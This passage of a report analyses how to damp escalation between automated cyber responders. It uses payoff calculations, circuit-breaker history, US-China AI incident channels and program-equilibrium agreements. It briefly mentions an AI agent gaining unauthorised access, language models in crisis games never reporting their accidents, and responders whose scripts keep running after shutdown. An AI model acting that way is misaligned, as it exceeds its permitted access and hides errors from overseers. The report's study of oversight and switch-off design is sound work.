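Suppose Tindall's responder now has a reaction slope of 1.3, Harrow's has a slope of 0.7, and both have a base level of 1. Tindall then settles at about 25.6 and Harrow at about 18.9. If Tindall cuts its slope to 0.7, both settle at (1 + 0.7) / (1 − 0.49), or about 3.3.

Harrow could do more with a cut of the same size. If it lowered its slope from 0.7 to 0.1, Tindall would settle at about 2.6 and Harrow at about 1.3. Harrow's cut lowers the product of the slopes to 0.13, compared with 0.49 for Tindall's, because each side's cut is multiplied by the other side's slope. The less aggressive side can therefore do more to calm an exchange, and it doesn't need the other's consent.

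A lower slope also weakens deterrence. Suppose an attacker gains 0.8 for each unit of harm it does and loses 1 for each unit it suffers. Harrow needs a slope of at least 0.8 to make attacks unprofitable, but an exchange with Tindall settles only if Harrow's slope is below 1/1.3, or about 0.77, so no slope does both. If better protection cut the attacker's gain to 0.5, a slope of 0.6 would deter attacks and still let the exchange settle, with Tindall at about 10.5 and Harrow at about 7.3.

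A cap limits how large a response can get but doesn't end the exchange. If Tindall had capped its floods at 200 requests a second on the night of the faulty backup job, Harrow would have answered each one with 300, and the two would have carried on at those levels until someone stepped in. A cap should therefore be combined with a limit on the number of responses.

Capped responses can also encourage repeated small attacks. If an attack gains the attacker 4 points and the largest permitted response takes away 3, the attacker gains 1 point each time and can attack again every week. The owner could raise the cap to 5, but mistaken responses would then do more harm. Alternatively, the owner could add up the harm from all of an attacker's attacks over a month and respond to the total, for example by ending a contract.

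Nobody has documented an exchange between real automated responders. The case for smaller responses is therefore based on calculations like these and on simulated games, in which generous and contrite rules recovered well from errors.

### Raising the tipping point

With its original payoffs, Harrow has a tipping point of 40%. This table shows how two measures would change it.

| Measure | Loss from striking a firm that blocks | Gain from striking a firm that strikes | Tipping point |
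|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| Spare capacity, which raises the payoff of blocking under attack from 2 to 4 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| A penalty of 2 for striking a firm that only blocks | 4 | 3 | 57% |
| Both | 4 | 1 | 80% |

Each of these changes lifts the tipping point above one half, so two firms that are slightly unsure of the payoffs should hold back.

Spare capacity works less well if it also helps firms that strike back. If it raised Harrow's payoff in a mutual fight from 5 to 6.5, the tipping point would be only 44%. A buyer should therefore prefer protection that helps most when the firm is holding back, such as a backup service for customers whose partner has been cut off.

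Protection costs money even in years without an attack. But each firm gains 5 when the pair moves from mutual striking to mutual blocking, so capacity that costs less than that pays for itself if it brings about the move. A penalty is cheaper for the firms, but someone has to establish who struck first, and if they get it wrong, the victim is punished.

### Checking before responding

Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. Suppose each detector raises a false alarm in 1% of quiet periods and misses 5% of attacks. If their errors are unrelated, both raise a false alarm in 0.01% of quiet periods, but the pair misses 9.75% of attacks, because an attack goes undetected if either detector misses it.

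The gain is much smaller if the same events trigger false alarms in both detectors. If half of each detector's false alarms come from shared causes, such as an unusual backup job, the pair still gives a false alarm in about 0.5% of quiet periods. A second product that examines the same traffic may therefore add little. Checking Harrow's schedule of planned jobs, or calling its engineers, provides different evidence.

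Checks cannot tell an owner whom to blame. That takes a confidence threshold for each suspect, based on current attack rates.

### Trading halts, price bands and batch auctions

Stock exchanges have the most experience with automatic pauses. The five-second pause during the 2010 flash crash seems to have helped, but a pause can also make people hurry.

On 4 January 2016, China began using a circuit breaker that stopped share trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index moved 5% and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%. The index fell far enough to trigger both halts that day. On 7 January it fell 5% in about the first 13 minutes of trading, and the fall reached 7% about two minutes after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the system that evening, saying that it wasn't the main cause of the fall but had done more harm than good.

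When the index is down 5%, an investor who needs cash that day knows that a further two-point fall will close the market, so waiting is risky. Each sale brings the closure nearer and gives the remaining investors more reason to sell. Traders call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) finds in a model that a circuit breaker makes prices more volatile and so more likely to reach the trigger. The events in China fit this, but we can't tell from them how much of the fall the breaker caused, because poor economic news and a weakening currency were also pushing shares down.

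The American market-wide limits are 7%, 13% and 20%. In March 2020 the market hit the 7% limit on four days and never reached 13%. A six-point gap gives investors less reason to rush to sell than a two-point gap, although the two markets differ in many other ways.

The United States also uses price bands for individual shares. For most large companies, nobody can trade more than 5% above or below the average price of the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. Sellers can still trade at prices inside the band, so they have less reason to fear being unable to sell. But on 24 August 2015 the bands set off nearly 1,300 halts in 471 shares and funds, which made it hard to work out what some of the funds were worth.

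Frequent batch auctions remove almost all of the reward for speed without halting trading. Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed them in the 2015 paper that described the race for speed. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then execute them together at one price. A trader who is a ten-thousandth of a second faster than a rival would benefit only if news arrived in the last ten-thousandth of a second before the auction, or 0.1% of the time. Traders would wait a twentieth of a second on average. The auctions would be less useful against panics than against races, because they wouldn't stop a large fund from pushing the price down over many batches.

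This suggests avoiding a known limit at which everything freezes for automated responders, because each side might try to strike just before the freeze. If two firms instead released any hostile responses together once an hour, being two seconds faster would rarely matter.

### The two effects of delay

A delay leaves time to find mistakes. Suppose Tindall's engineers find half of the remaining faults each hour. A one-hour delay would prevent half of the strikes that faults would otherwise cause, and a four-hour delay would prevent 94%.

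A delay also rewards whoever breaks an agreement first. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies this in a model of two firms developing AI. Each firm chooses how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a slower, steady rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The firms can race at full speed or keep pace with safety research. Each sees its rival's progress only after a lag, when the rival releases its model.

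A pacing agreement can hold at intermediate risk because a firm that sees the other break it will start to race. If that response takes longer, the firm that broke the agreement builds a larger lead first. The result depends on the level of risk.

- At low risk, no equilibrium keeps both firms pacing, however short the lag. Either firm would do better to race whatever the other did.
- At intermediate risk, pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is no longer than a critical length.
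- At high risk, pacing is an equilibrium at any lag, since the danger alone is enough to deter a breach.

At every lag and every level of risk, racing is also an equilibrium.

Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, β the rate at which it shrinks as its rival's capability grows, and g the speed of safety research as a share of full speed. If the risk is the same whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, it counts as low if it is below (1 − g)(α − β) and high if it is at or above (1 − g)α. With α at 2, β at 1 and g at one half, these cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The next table applies the paper's formula to those values and a discount rate of 3. A period is the time a firm at full speed takes to gain one unit of capability.

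| Rate of disaster per period | Longest lag at which pacing can hold, in periods |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | any |

A modest fall in the perceived danger can therefore make the same lag too long for the agreement to hold. With a lag of half a period, the firms could keep to the agreement at a disaster rate of 0.9 but not at 0.8.

In the model, the lag is the time before a firm sees a breach, and firms don't deliberately wait after seeing it. A deliberate wait of the same length would probably give the offender a similar head start, but this is an inference. The model also describes a development race in which firms face a common disaster, and firms that exchange attacks may not face one. To shorten the lag, Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could let an outside evaluator such as METR track their internal progress.

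A firm can keep most of the benefit of delay if it blocks at once and retaliates later. Suppose a rival that breaks a truce gains 2 units an hour until the firm retaliates, then loses 18. Breaking the truce benefits the rival only if the firm takes more than nine hours to retaliate, so a four-hour delay is safe. If an immediate block cuts the rival's gain to 0.5 units an hour, the firm could wait up to 36 hours.

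### Human approval

Requiring a person to approve each hostile response adds delay, and that person may notice something the designers didn't foresee. This works only if the person has time to think. Tindall's 400 bursts a year come to about one a day, which an engineer could investigate properly. If all 400 arrived in an hour, the engineer would have nine seconds for each and would probably approve most of them unread.

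The same problem worries some military analysts. In late November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after their talks included this. ("SI", short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that unless leaders define which decisions must stay with people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

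A firm can avoid this vagueness by writing down who approves a strike, what evidence that person must see and how many approvals one person may give in an hour. If requests exceed that limit, the responder should only block attacks.

### Hotlines and incident channels

A hotline lets one side explain an accident before the other treats it as an attack. On 25 September 2026 the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes China's State Council confirming this the next day in nearly the same words.

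The channel had not visibly started work by early December. On 10 November, Bessent still described it as something the two sides "had agreed to establish", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still didn't specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November and then announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. Neither side seems to have been publicly reported using the channel, although governments might keep an alert secret.

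Paul Triolo, a specialist in China and technology policy, told VOA that for a US-China AI incident channel to work, both governments would first need to make their own AI companies report serious incidents (*US, China plan AI incident channel*). They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one country notifies the other, and would probably need technical staff. He thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on incidents that do major physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close.

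If unauthorised access triggered the channel, officials would probably use it often enough to become familiar with each other, but they might start to ignore the alerts. If only disasters triggered it, the channel might stay silent for years and then fail when somebody needed it. *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), says in the rest of its title that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". The two countries' navies have such a habit. They held their annual talks on military safety at sea in Shanghai in November, according to Arab News' *China, US hold annual maritime military safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

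A telephone line between people is useful only if automated responders wait long enough for someone to answer. A direct link between the systems is faster. Danielsson and Uthemann propose something similar for finance, with banks' AI systems connected directly to those of the authorities that supervise them.

The other side may also lie. Suppose Tindall receives 380 attacks and 20 faults in a year, and that every owner of a faulty system reports the fault, but 10% of attackers also falsely claim one. Tindall would get 58 such messages, but only 20 (34%) would be true. When it gets a message, Tindall should therefore keep the block in place and postpone retaliation while someone checks the records.

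A channel also needs people or systems that will use it, and the models in Payne's crisis games never reported their accidents.

### Using different systems

When many firms run the same responder, one flaw can trigger every copy at once. Danielsson and Uthemann argue similarly that differences between investors help to stabilise market prices, and that shared signals remove those differences.

Suppose ten firms use one product, which has a 2% chance each year of a bad update that makes it attack by mistake. If attacks by four firms are enough to draw in the rest, the yearly chance of a general conflict from this cause is 2%. If the firms instead use five unrelated products with the same risk, two firms to each, at least two products have to fail in the same year, and the chance of that is about 0.4%.

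Small incidents become more common, however, because the chance that at least one product fails in a year rises to almost 10%. The number of pairings to test also grows from one to 15, counting each product against itself. The products must also differ in more than name, because if all five bought their list of suspicious addresses from the same supplier, a single error in the list could set off all ten firms.

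### Agreements that machines might make

A firm that wants to disarm may hold back because disarming alone would hurt it. It can make a conditional commitment, which binds it to disarm only if the other firm makes the same commitment. If Harrow and Tindall each promise to disarm only after the other has done so, neither will ever disarm, so each promise has to take effect as soon as the other firm makes a matching one.

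Software can make such promises more precise. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz considered players who each submit a program that can read the other's code before choosing an action. The program can be simple: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two copies of this program cooperate and get 3 each. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even without repeated play.

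The same approach could apply to the decision to automate. In the earlier example with a 0.4% yearly chance of a false exchange from each system, each firm loses 10 a year if neither automates and 12 if both do, but either could cut its own loss to 8 by automating alone. If each firm's software kept people in charge only while the other's did the same, automating would raise a firm's loss from 10 to 12.

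This result assumes that each side sees the exact code the other will run, and that nobody can change it afterwards. Tennenholtz's simple program is also fragile, because one extra space in the other side's code would lead to mutual defection. Harrow and Tindall bought the same product and could start with identical programs, but the programs would stop cooperating as soon as one side installed an update.

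*Robust Program Equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) describes a program that doesn't need an exact match. It cooperates with a small probability, such as 5%, and otherwise simulates how the other program would respond to it and does the same. The 5% chance prevents two such programs from simulating each other forever, ending the chain of simulations after about 20 steps on average. The program still requires access to working code and enough computing power. Letting a rival read the code may also expose weaknesses to an attacker, so firms might prefer to have a trusted third party inspect both programs.

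#### Safe Pareto improvements

Some agreements can help even if nobody knows how the agents would settle a dispute. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) considers owners who have representatives play a game for them. The owners change the representatives' instructions so that, however the representatives choose to play, neither owner does worse than under the original instructions.

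Suppose Harrow's and Tindall's agents dispute who pays for an outage. Each can insist or concede. If one insists and the other concedes, the one that insists earns its owner 6 and the other earns its owner 2. If both concede, each owner gets 4. If both insist, the agents flood each other's networks and each owner loses 10.

The owners could tell their agents to replace the flood with a token one, in which each owner loses only 1, but to treat it as a loss of 10 when deciding what to do. If the agents bargain as before, the only outcome that changes is a fight, which now does the owners much less harm. The owners don't need to predict how often the agents will fight.

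The instruction to treat the loss as 10 is essential, because without it the token flood would leave both owners worse off. The dispute is a game of chicken. Without the token flood, in the equilibrium where both agents choose at random, each insists one time in seven and the owners average 3.71. With the token flood and the instruction, they average 3.90. But if the agents went by the true loss of 1, each would insist 40% of the time, and the average would drop to 3.20.

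The proof assumes that representatives play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions, and that they never choose an action that is worse for them than another, whatever the other representative does. The owners must also be able to trust each other's instructions, since Harrow would gain by secretly telling its agent to insist more often.

The assumption about names is doubtful for today's language models, because their choices in the crisis tests varied with the details of the prompt. An owner should therefore run the agents under both sets of instructions and compare how often they insist. Agents have also agreed on truces without such an arrangement, but the owners had no guarantee that the terms would suit them.

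### Matching the measure to the problem

This table starts from what an analyst has found.

| Diagnosis | Measure to try first | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two slopes multiply to nearly 1 or more | Lower the slope and limit the size and number of responses | Repeated small attacks may pay | Calculation and simulated games |
| Firms arm because others are arming | Spare capacity and penalties for striking first | Money spent in quiet years | Theory |
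| Many alerts are false | A second detector that uses different evidence | More missed attacks | Calculation |
| The culprit is often unclear | Block, and retaliate only on very strong evidence | Weaker deterrence against careful attackers | Theory, partly supported by real cases |
| The exchange is too fast for people | Block at once and delay retaliation | A head start for whoever breaks a truce | Calculation, and theory from AI races |
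| Players race to be first | Release actions in batches | A short wait for everyone | Theory |
| Each side misreads the other's accidents | An incident channel | False claims of accident | Little so far for AI |
| Many firms run the same product | Different products and data | More small incidents and more testing | Theory and calculation |
| Neither side dares to disarm alone | A conditional commitment that both can verify | Exposes code or settings | Theory |
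| Retaliation hurts its owner whatever others do | Remove it | Any deterrence it provided | The firm's own payoffs |

If several rows apply, a firm should start with the last one. If retaliating always leaves the firm worse off, it has no reason to pay for a better way to retaliate.

### Testing a measure

The protocol for estimating an agent's slope can also show whether a damping measure works. The tester runs the agent with and without the measure, in random order, and changes nothing else. In the earlier example, 30 runs at each of two levels of hostility gave each slope a margin of error of about ±0.25, so the margin for the difference between two slopes is about ±0.35. That is precise enough to confirm a fall from 1.5 to 0.6 but not one from 0.8 to 0.6. Even with 120 runs at each level, the margin would be about ±0.18, only just small enough to confirm a fall of 0.2.

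The tester should use the same runs to measure how much an attacker could gain by exploiting the measure. To test a cap on retaliation, the tester can run a script that makes many small raids. To test a delay, the script can break a truce and grab what it can before the reply. The script's author should know the measure in detail, because a real attacker may learn about it too. If a measure works only while it is secret, the tester should make a separate estimate of the losses to expect once it leaks.

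Measures can also interfere with each other. A second detector that takes 30 seconds to reach a decision is useless if the responder acts after two seconds. If the tester has time for only one combined test, it should include all the measures the firm plans to use.

### Signs of escalation and when to switch off

These signs are worth an automatic alarm.

- Each response in an exchange is larger than the one before. Two increases in a row are enough to justify a look.
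- The time between responses is getting shorter.
- The responder is hitting addresses it has never hit before, or partners.
- A growing share of its targets turn out to be innocent.
- It answers large attacks more steeply than small ones, which means that an exchange that usually dies out could run away after a bigger shock.
- A rival or major partner has changed its product or settings, so the old estimate of its slope no longer holds.
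- The other side has stopped or repaired damage, and the responder is still attacking.

The switch-off rule should be simple enough for a program outside the responder to enforce. For Tindall, the rule could stop all hostile responses, but not blocking, if the responder has already struck the same address twice in an hour, if two detectors disagree about the cause, if the other side reports a fault, or if the responder stops sending records of its actions. Only a named person would be allowed to turn retaliation back on, after finding out what happened. Permission to retaliate would also expire every 24 hours unless that person renewed it, so retaliation would switch off if the responder were forgotten.

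On the night of the backup job, the limit of two strikes would have been enough on its own. Tindall would have sent floods of 150 and about 338 requests a second, and Harrow's last reply, eight seconds after the start, would have been about 506. Without the limit, the traffic reached nearly 5,800. An attacker who knew the limit could provoke two strikes and then continue without risking a third, but it would still have to get past the block.

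Tindall should rehearse the shutdown on a test network at least as often as it updates the product. The engineers need to time how long hostile traffic takes to reach zero, and to look for scripts the responder started that keep running after it has stopped.
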